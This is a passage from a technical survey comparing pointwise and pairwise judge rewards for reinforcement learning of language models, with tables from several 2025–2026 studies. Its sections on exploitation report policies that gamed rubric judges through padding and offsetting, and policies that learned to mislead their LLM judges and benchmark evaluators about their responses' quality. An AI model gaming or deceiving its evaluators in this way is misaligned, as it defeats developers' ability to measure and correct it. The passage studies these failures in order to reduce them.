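With scores, only responses above the group's mean are reinforced. Response A raises that mean to 0.86, so response B falls below it and is discouraged. With win rates, B is reinforced because it is in the top half of the group.

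This depends on counting each comparison as a full win or loss. If the reward is instead the average Bradley-Terry probability of winning, calculated from the same scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.017, a third of the raw scores' standard deviation. The advantages are +1.72, −0.38, −0.57 and −0.76, the same as those from the raw scores. A pairwise reward can therefore have a smaller spread than a pointwise one and still train the policy the same way.

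Whether even spacing helps depends on which errors the judge makes. Suppose the judge overrated A, which deserved 0.85. The correct scores would be evenly spaced, and both formats would give the advantages in the last column. The mistake doesn't change the win rates, because A wins all its comparisons either way. With scores, it turns B's advantage from positive to negative and nearly halves the penalty on D.

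Errors among close responses, by contrast, change advantages more with win rates than with scores. If the scores in the table are the true values and each reading carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, a new reading would put B and C in the wrong order about 36 per cent of the time. If B and C swapped scores, each one's advantage would change by 0.19 with scores and by 0.89 with win rates. The even spacing of win rates thus limits the harm from one badly wrong score but magnifies small mistakes in order. Such mistakes should be common late in training, when most rollouts are supposed to be close in quality.

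In Pref-GRPO's conversion test, GRPO divided the rewards by their standard deviation in both runs, so the small gain must have come from the spacing between rewards or from chance.

### Optimisers that do not divide

Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so the scale of the reward affects its updates. In the example, switching from scores to win rates raises A's advantage from 0.09 to 0.50, a factor of 5.6, and makes D's 12.5 times as large. With plain gradient steps, this is much like raising the learning rate. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight changes, adjusts for their recent size, which cancels most of any factor that applies to every group. But larger advantages still make the KL penalty relatively weaker. A pairwise run that learns faster under Dr. GRPO should therefore be compared with a pointwise run whose learning rate and KL penalty were tuned separately.

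The scale also affects how much each prompt counts. Under Dr. GRPO, a group whose scores vary widely moves the policy more than a group with nearly equal scores. Win rates remove most of this difference because, when eight responses are ranked consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33, however close the responses are.

One argument for dividing by the standard deviation comes from *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which studies rewards that mark answers right or wrong. On prompts where the reward varies more, the gradient can change more quickly, so a long step is more likely to overshoot. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the steps on those prompts and lengthens them on others. Ge and colleagues prove that this gives a better bound on convergence speed if the average standard deviation is below 0.4, assuming that each question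 has one correct answer and that learning on one prompt does not interfere with another.

In experiments on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing within each prompt worked better than using one global figure or not dividing at all. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

This argument does not fully apply to judges. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G responses are right. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when half are right and 0.33 when one is, so it reflects how hard the prompt is for the policy. The standard deviation of a judge's scores also reflects noise. If the rewards are full rankings of groups of the same size, the standard deviation is the same for every prompt, so dividing by it cannot adapt the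 step to the prompt.

### Low variance and slow learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* provides the best evidence that spread matters. Razin and colleagues analyse training without this division and prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of rewards among the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. If v is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks the responses.

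To test this, Razin and colleagues treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several substitutes. One substitute ranked every response correctly but gave them similar scores. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with substitutes that ranked only about two thirds of pairs correctly but spread the scores further apart. After one pass through the data, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

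All the reward models had been normalised to the same overall scale, so multiplying scores by a constant would have made no difference. The variance of their scores for a prompt therefore measures how much a reward separates responses to the same prompt, relative to how much it varies overall. Win rates within a group do very well by this measure because every group averages one half, so all their variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Converting scores to win rates could therefore speed up learning when the optimiser doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

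These experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the group's other responses from each response's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so squeezing all of a group's scores towards their mean by the same proportion would leave the advantages unchanged. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat a comparison of public reward models, but they did not repeat the test with the squeezed scores, a test that would have shown whether the division removes the handicap.

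A wide spread of rewards also has to reflect real differences in response quality. Among the public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy, and training on it increased its own reward the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Similarly, if a pairwise judge gives widely different scores to responses it cannot reliably rank, the policy may learn the wrong thing faster.

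### Quality beside other rewards

When developers add a reward for correct formatting, as in *Tournament-GRPO*, the scale of the judge's reward matters even under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Suppose A, B and C in the example each receive 1 for formatting and D receives 0.

| Response | Scores, total normalised | Win rates, total normalised | Scores, normalised separately | Win rates, normalised separately |
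|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.74 | +0.99 | +2.29 | +1.92 |
| B | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.20 | +1.02 |
| C | +0.48 | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| D | −1.72 | −1.65 | −2.49 | −3.07 |

When GRPO normalises the total, the gap between A and C is 0.26 with scores and 0.88 with win rates, compared with 2.29 and 1.79 without the formatting reward. The formatting reward therefore reduces the influence of quality almost ninefold with scores and by half with win rates. A pairwise run could produce better writing for this reason alone, and a developer could get much the same benefit by multiplying the pointwise scores by seven before adding the formatting reward.

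GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method of normalising each reward separately, removes this effect. The last two columns show its advantages before the final rescaling across the batch. The gap between A and C returns to 2.29 and 1.79, and the remaining difference between the formats comes from spacing. GDPO applies any weights after normalising, so a weight of one half on formatting means the same whichever format the judge uses.

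However, separate normalisation does not distinguish real differences in quality from noise. If the four scores differ only by chance, GDPO still gives quality as much influence as formatting. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments because programs checked the answers. Changing the weights does not always work as intended either. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, cutting the weight on length to three quarters or one half changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Rewarding short answers only if they were correct had a clearer effect, raising GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

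Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation can stop a model from learning one of its rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a formatting reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GRPO produced correctly formatted output 76 per cent of the time and GDPO 81 per cent. GRPO without the division never produced correctly formatted output, although its accuracy was only a point below ordinary GRPO's. They attribute this failure to unstable training. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, the division scales up a difference in formatting to match differences in correctness on other prompts. Without the division, the formatting difference stays comparatively small.

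Wang and colleagues concluded from a test with an added CLIP score that pairwise rewards stabilise training with other rewards. But if they added the two rewards before normalising, the same arithmetic applies, and the win rates may have outweighed the CLIP score because they were widely spread. Scaling up a pointwise reward before adding the CLIP score would test this explanation.

### Ties and forced choices

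A group of equally good responses provides no training signal about quality. When a pointwise judge gives them all the same score, their advantages under GRPO are zero, and DAPO discards the group.

A pairwise judge that must always choose a winner cannot produce this result. Comparing every pair among four responses gives six wins, which cannot be divided equally among the four. If the judge decides each comparison by tossing a coin, the possible outcomes are as follows.

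| Wins | Chance (%) | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 37.5 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 37.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 12.5 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 12.5 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

Coin tosses produce the same advantages as a perfect ranking of four clearly different responses in three cases out of eight. In the other cases, the advantages are just as large on average. When every pair has a winner, the responses in a group of even size can't all have the same number of wins, so DAPO's filter would never remove such a group.

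Dr. GRPO does slightly better here, because random verdicts tend to give less extreme win rates than a consistent ranking does. In groups of eight, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of 0.19 when verdicts are coin tosses and 0.33 when they follow a consistent ranking. The smaller spread is a useful sign of uncertainty, but GRPO removes it by dividing by the standard deviation. It is also lost when the optimiser receives only ranks, as in ArenaRL.

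When a judge picks at random between nearly equal responses, its choices favour neither in the long run, so they mainly make training noisier. A biased judge does more harm. If it always picks the longer response in a near-tie, each of those choices pushes the policy towards longer responses as strongly as a clear preference would.

Allowing ties helps, but a single mistaken verdict can still have a large effect. Suppose a judge compares four responses in pairs, each tie counts as half a win, and five of the six comparisons are tied. The winner of the sixth has a win rate of 2/3, the loser 1/3 and the other two responses 1/2. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, even if the sixth verdict was wrong.

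Pointwise scores can have the same problem. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8 give the last response an advantage of +1.73, even if the extra point is noise. Reward models that return many decimal places almost never produce exact ties, and GRPO enlarges their smallest differences in the same way. Coarse scores avoid some of these false signals but also tie responses that really differ, and the policy learns nothing from those differences.

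### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

Forcing a judge to choose between two responses discards both the size of the difference between them and the judge's uncertainty about it. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) keeps both. A judge assesses each response, and a small model turns the assessment into a score. The method then uses labelled examples to estimate how far such scores are usually wrong, and gives each response an interval meant to contain its true reward 90 per cent of the time.

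If response i's interval has midpoint c_i and half-width h_i, its advantage in a group of G is

A_i = (1/G) Σ_j ω_ij (c_i − c_j), where ω_ij = λ / (h_i + h_j + λ).

The constant λ controls how strongly uncertainty reduces a comparison's weight. If the intervals have no width, every weight is 1 and the result is the same as Dr. GRPO's. The method does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences between midpoints remain small.

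In one Range-GRPO example, three responses have score intervals of 0.30–1.00, 0.50–0.56 and 0.40–0.46. With midpoints alone, the second response has an advantage of −0.007, because the first has a higher midpoint. But the first response's score is very uncertain, so Range-GRPO, with λ set to 1, weights the second response's loss to the first by 0.72 and its win over the third by 0.94. This raises the second response's advantage to +0.002. UARM, an earlier method, multiplies each response's total advantage by a measure of confidence, so it can shrink the advantage but never change its sign.

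These sign changes are small. In the researchers' example from a real training run, a correct response's advantage changes from about −0.002 to +0.003, while the one incorrect response has an advantage of about −0.68 when computed from midpoints alone. The weighting is also mild. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no half-width can exceed 0.5, and with λ at 1, complete uncertainty about both responses only halves the weight of their comparison.

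The researchers first tested the method on a simple selection task with GPT-2-small, averaging three runs. Range-GRPO chose the best candidate 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for Dr. GRPO using the interval midpoints as rewards. The lead is uncertain because the standard deviations between runs were 7.7 and 14.1 points respectively. Ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, did worse than Dr. GRPO, which does not, by 2.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points when the reward was the bottom, middle and top of the interval. This would be expected if the division magnifies noise, but these differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

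A larger test trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 labelled mathematics prompts and 1,024 unlabelled prompts from other subjects. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7 per cent on mathematics and 56.6 per cent on other subjects. TraPO, the strongest of the other methods, averaged 40.6 and 52.9, and UARM averaged 39.1 and 50.0. The test did not include Dr. GRPO with the same midpoints, so its results cannot separate the effect of weighting the comparisons from the effect of better-calibrated scores.

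## Which format a policy exploits more easily

Supporters of each format argue that theirs makes reward hacking harder. Their evidence is hard to compare because studies of rubric scores and studies of comparisons have mostly examined different faults.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric for the reply has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that it clearly states when to seek urgent care. A bad reply can earn a high reward in three ways.

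- Misapplication: the judge credits the urgent-care criterion because the reply mentions doctors somewhere.
- Omission: the rubric has no criterion against false or irrelevant statements, so adding them costs nothing.
- Offsetting: the reply leaves out the urgent-care advice, meets the other nine criteria and scores 0.9.

Comparing replies does not reliably prevent misapplication, because a judge can also misread replies when comparing them. It does not prevent omission if the pairwise judge uses the same rubric. It could prevent offsetting, since a judge that picks the better reply overall does not add up points. But a pointwise judge that gives a single overall rating does not add up points either, and some pairwise judges do. ArenaRL's judge, for example, scores both replies on each criterion and picks the one with the higher total.

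### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured errors in applying a rubric separately from omissions in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, and each question had its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward came from how the judges applied the criteria.

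Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel on the starting model's responses (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | rose from 39 to 65 |
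| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in much the same way. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern recurred in both fields and at all three sizes.

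GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35 per cent, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the exact claim. A pairwise judge that reads the same criteria could make all of these mistakes. It might catch some if the other response met a criterion in full, but this experiment did not test that.

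### Rubric Dropout and the gap between two judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the gap between the scores of a training judge and a stronger judge on questions outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from HealthBench-Hard, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers against the benchmark's physician-written criteria. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for every rollout.

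Both scores rose until around step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on scientific questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The gap between the two judges' scores at any one time is weak evidence of hacking, because GPT-4o-mini may just be more lenient than Claude. Yang and colleagues rely instead on the gap widening during training, which a constant bias in either judge cannot cause. The gap could also have widened because Claude's errors changed as the policy's style changed, but hacking better fits the responses from late in training, which consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

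To reduce the hacking, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns a reward only some of the time. The table gives Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B, with the last two columns averaged over steps 400 to 600.

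| Test and share of criteria dropped | Best score | Late score | Late gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA (science), none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA (science), about half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout raised the late scores much more than the best scores, so its main benefit was a slower decline. On ResearchQA, the policy trained with dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The medical gain of 1.9 points could be due to chance, but dropout reduced the share of wrongly credited criteria in both fields at all three model sizes. It works entirely within pointwise scoring and needs no extra judge calls.

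### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies a rubric well can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against its starting model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

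On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this pattern, because about 90 per cent of their weight went to things a response should contain and less than 9 per cent to whether its claims were correct or whether it avoided something undesirable. The policy met 27.6 per cent of the criteria for required content before training and 42.5 per cent after, while the share it met for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

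The researchers instructed the judges without a rubric to score conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Part of the reversal therefore comes from the researchers' choice of a different standard. But false claims make a medical answer worse under any reasonable standard, so that choice does not explain the whole reversal.

These judges also read both responses side by side, but the policy had never trained against them and so had no chance to learn their weaknesses. The result therefore does not establish that rubric-free comparisons would have been a safer training reward. A rubric-free judge that scores one response at a time could also notice padding and errors. Comparisons can help find what a rubric lacks, as in the method by Rezaei and colleagues that turns differences between responses into new criteria.

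### When easy points offset a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests offsetting by changing how the judge's verdicts become a reward while keeping the criteria and the optimiser fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, three times for each reward. They measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, and appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not supply training rewards, scored both.

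| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, credited only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
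| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the resulting policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required a referral that was not buried in text. Shorter responses and different weights barely helped. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving the whole list a single rating recovered nearly two fifths.

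The researchers also edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test what each reward favored. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8. Grouping therefore seems to have helped by removing easy points, without adding a large penalty for the serious failure.

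More than 60 per cent of the lost appropriateness did not return. The researchers attribute this to ProRubric's reward still being a sum across groups. Their test with a single group counts against this explanation, because appropriateness stayed at 36.9 even with no sum across groups. However, that run had a weaker training signal, because all the responses to a prompt earned the same reward about two thirds of the time. Another likely cause is that the training judge misapplied the criteria. After training, on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family passed responses that DeepSeek failed, up from about a quarter before training.

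All the rewards in the table are pointwise, so developers can reduce offsetting without comparing responses. A single rating is not always the best way to do this, though. In science, neither the single rating nor word-for-word grouping recovered more than 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. In writing, there was no loss to recover, because the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

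*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the reward is a single number, GRPO always gives the higher-reward response in a group the higher advantage, however badly it does on qualities the number does not capture. A win rate is also a single number, so switching to it does not avoid the problem. The paper instead calculates a separate advantage for each of several dimensions of preference and takes their weighted sum. Exploiting one dimension then benefits a policy only if the weighted gain exceeds the weighted losses on the others, so a large enough gain can still offset a failure.

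### Distracting features in comparisons

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features sway a judge in each format. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, recorded which one the judge preferred, and had a language model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. They told the model to keep the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

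The rewrites reversed about 35 per cent of the judge's preferences when it compared the two responses, and about 9 per cent when it scored each from 1 to 7. The figures were similar for all three features. Larger judges were not reliably better. In comparisons, Llama 3.3 70B changed its preference more often than Llama 3.2 3B (37.8 against 32.8 per cent), but Qwen2.5 72B did so less often than Qwen2.5 3B (32.3 against 38.0 per cent).

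In a second test, both responses followed every formatting instruction, so neither was better by the judges' criterion. When scoring the responses separately, the four judges gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When comparing them directly, the judges called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt allowed it.

Coarse scores may explain part of the difference. A judge that gave every response a 5 would never reverse a preference, but it would also give a policy nothing to learn from. Another test suggests that the scores did still distinguish better responses from worse ones. When one response broke an instruction, making that response more assertive had little effect on how accurately scoring identified the better one. The same change made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions.

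These results are a reason for caution about using comparisons as rewards, but Tripathi and colleagues did not train a policy. Their four judges are now old and answered without reasoning first. Many developers also use a probability-weighted average score as the reward. These scores rarely tie, and GRPO would magnify any small difference caused by a distracting feature. A pairwise judge can also be better at detecting real differences. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, Chang and colleagues trained better image generators on comparisons than on single ratings.

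### Policies that mislead their judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in both formats. Most of their experiments used pointwise scores from 0 to 9, and a smaller experiment used each response's win rate within its group. gpt-oss-120b labelled the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges. The policies were trained against these judges, and gpt-oss-120b then evaluated the results.

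Judges that answered without reasoning were easy to exploit in both formats. The policies' rewards kept rising while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell. In the pointwise experiments, larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned first also earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, which made those judges seem much better. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judge about the quality of their responses. This happened with both formats, and the same behaviour misled GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard v2. The table shows scores on that benchmark for policies trained from Llama 3.1 8B.

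| Reward format | Training judge | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | Qwen3-4B | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Win rate within the group | Qwen3-8B | 90.8 | 86.2 |

High scores here largely reflect how well a policy misled GPT-4.1. By that measure, the pairwise policy exploited its evaluator more effectively on hard prompts, but the comparison is not a fair test of the formats. The pairwise policy was trained with a judge twice as large, and Liu and colleagues did not match the number of training steps. Arena-Hard also compares responses in pairs, so the pairwise policy was trained on the kind of judgement it faced in the test.

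The judges misapplied their instructions, which already required them to treat attempts to manipulate the score as very poor quality. Under pairwise comparison, the policy could also exploit the judge by writing text that made the competing response look worse. Such text earns no reward when a judge scores each response alone.

### Biases that cancel and biases that remain

Comparing responses removes any error that affects every response to a prompt equally, but GRPO already does this by subtracting the group mean. Neither removes a judge's preference for length, flattery or any other feature that only some responses have. Tests by Tripathi and colleagues suggest that such preferences can be stronger in comparisons, relative to how well the judge distinguishes quality. If so, using comparisons with GRPO can enlarge an error that the policy can exploit.

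Converting scores to ranks also limits how much a single trick can raise a rollout's advantage. If one of eight rollouts uses a trick to score far above the other seven, which score nearly the same, its advantage under GRPO is about +2.65 with raw scores and +1.53 with ranks. The trick should therefore spread more slowly with ranks. However, ranks also magnify a slight preference for length among responses with close scores. Once all the rollouts use a trick equally, it no longer affects their advantages in either format, but a rollout without it is still penalized.

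Several results are consistent with pairwise rewards being harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues saw no drift towards unnaturally dark images with Pref-GRPO, and the policies from *Tournament-GRPO* kept their lead under an unseen judge. Xu and colleagues also expect the flattening of the sigmoid to discourage the policy from seeking more reward on prompts it already wins. None of this isolates the effect of asking the same judge to compare responses instead of scoring them.

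### Exploiting the same judge in both formats

The closest test of that effect is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the pointwise baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the average of eight votes. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could measure hacking directly, as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and actual correctness. In the baseline, the reward rose while both this correlation and the policy's accuracy fell.

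Kenton and colleagues report that the policy hacked pairwise preferences faster than a baseline matched on judgements. This is evidence against the view that comparison is inherently more robust, but it comes from a task that suits pointwise judging. Each solution is either right or wrong, so a judge that must choose between two wrong solutions has to use some criterion other than correctness. The result could differ for essays or travel plans, where the judge has no such fixed standard.

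The paper's main method still gives the judge one solution, but the policy also acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the baseline and 77.3 for training on the true answers. The critic needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

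Comparing policies after the same number of training steps may also be unfair. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so the policy had probably changed less by any given step. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, however, ranks moved the policy away from its starting point faster than raw scores did. Comparing policies at the same KL distance from the starting model would largely correct for such differences, but none of these studies measures exploitation in both formats that way.

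In *Echo-N1*, by contrast, hacking appeared later with a win probability than with the raw score. The two findings are compatible because *Echo-N1* calculated the win probability from the same model's scores, whereas Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to compare responses. Flattening a reward may delay hacking even if asking for comparisons makes the judge easier to exploit.

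## Best-of-n selection and the format of the final evaluation

When two policies train on different rewards, the size of the advantages, the strength of the KL penalty and chance can all affect which one is better. Best-of-n selection avoids these complications because a pointwise and a pairwise judge each pick one response from the same n samples of a single policy, so any difference in quality comes from the judges' choices.

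A judge that selects well may still train a policy badly, because best-of-n selection only requires the top response to be right, while GRPO uses the whole ranking. Suppose a judge puts the best of 16 responses first and ranks the other 15 in reverse order. It selects the right response, but its ranking has a correlation of −0.65 with the true one, and GRPO would train the policy to prefer the worst response to the second best. Conversely, a judge that only swaps the top two responses always selects the wrong one, but with evenly spaced rewards the swap changes each of their advantages by just 0.22.

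Training also moves the policy away from the responses on which developers tested the judge. According to the survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues, judges that score every step of a solution often select answers better than judges that score only the whole solution, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they may suffer severe reward hacking.

### The cost of choosing from sixteen

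Scoring 16 responses individually takes 16 calls. A knockout tournament takes 15, with 8 in the first round, then 4, 2 and 1. Comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120.

| Method | Calls | Responses read | Calls, both orders | Responses read, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response | 16 | 16 | – | – |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| All pairs | 120 | 240 | 240 | 480 |

The knockout takes one fewer call than pointwise scoring, but the judge reads almost twice as many responses. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it reads almost four times as many, and a pointwise judge could score every response nearly four times with about the same amount of reading. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which selects actions for command-line agents, includes an option that takes less computation, in which the judge reads all the candidates in one call and picks one.

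A knockout tournament works best when several candidates are good. If only one of the 16 solutions is correct and the judge prefers it in 85 per cent of matches, it wins all four rounds 52 per cent of the time.

### Knockouts on mathematics problems

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge for such knockouts. It reads two solutions to a mathematics problem, reasons about both and marks each as correct or incorrect. A solution marked correct beats one marked incorrect. If both are marked correct, one advances at random, and if both are marked incorrect, both are eliminated. The method pairs only solutions with different final answers and stops when all remaining solutions have the same answer.

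The first two columns of results below show accuracy on MATH-500 with solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, which solves 42.0 per cent of the problems in a single attempt. The last two columns are averages over three policies and n = 16, 32 and 64.

| Selector | n = 16 | n = 64 | MATH-500, average | Olympiad Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference model, no reasoning | 48.0 | 49.0 | 62.4 | 27.8 |
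| EurusRM, scores whole solutions | 55.2 | 53.4 | 66.1 | 30.0 |
| RLHFlow (Llama data), scores each step | 55.5 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 28.1 |
| Most common answer, no judge | 57.0 | 58.8 | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge with knockout | 61.0 | 65.6 | 73.0 | 33.9 |

PairJudge beat the best pointwise model on MATH-500 by 6.7 points, but the pairwise format probably explains little of this. The other pairwise model, which did not reason, had the lowest average on MATH-500 of all the selectors tested. The pointwise models also gave scores without writing out their reasoning, and taking the most common answer beat all of them on average.

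Liu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with a pointwise critic that also reasons. They trained both judges from the same base model, with the same problems and computing budget, and had them select from Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to MATH-500. The critic discarded the solutions it marked as wrong and took the most common remaining answer. With 16, 32 and 64 candidates, PairJudge reached 78.3, 78.9 and 79.2 per cent and the critic 77.6, 78.2 and 78.6, a difference of three or four problems out of 500.

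The critic did worse when its probability of "correct" served as a score. Accuracy fell from 78.6 per cent with 16 candidates to 76.4 per cent with 64, probably because a larger set contains more wrong solutions that the critic overrates. Its probabilities were also erratic, at 0.0006 for one correct solution and 0.9999 for another that used the same steps.

### One judge used in both ways

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, compared pointwise and pairwise selection using the same judge model, GPT-5 mini, and the same criteria. The judge received five prompts, most of them about a single aspect of a solution, such as logical soundness. In the pointwise version, each prompt asks the judge to approve or reject one solution, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In the pairwise version, each prompt asks which of two solutions is better,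 and the five verdicts decide each match in a knockout tournament. A third version drops the separate aspects and instead asks for five general verdicts on which solution is better.

The table shows the results of choosing among eight GPT-5.2 solutions. HMMT is a student mathematics tournament, and Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects. The chess tests require a legal move, which is marked right or wrong, and a strong move, which a chess engine scores in pawns.

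| Test | Approvals, one at a time | Comparisons by aspect | General comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (%) | 78.0 | 82.7 | 69.3 |
| HMMT (%) | 36.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 12.7 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Chess, legal move (%) | 62.0 | 70.0 | 61.7 |
| Chess, strong move (pawns) | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.52 |

Comparisons by aspect also beat approvals on all five tests when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. In seven of the ten cases, the 95 per cent interval for the gap excluded zero. This is good evidence that comparing helps when the criteria stay the same. However, approvals beat general comparisons in nine of the ten cases, so breaking the question into aspects mattered more than the format.

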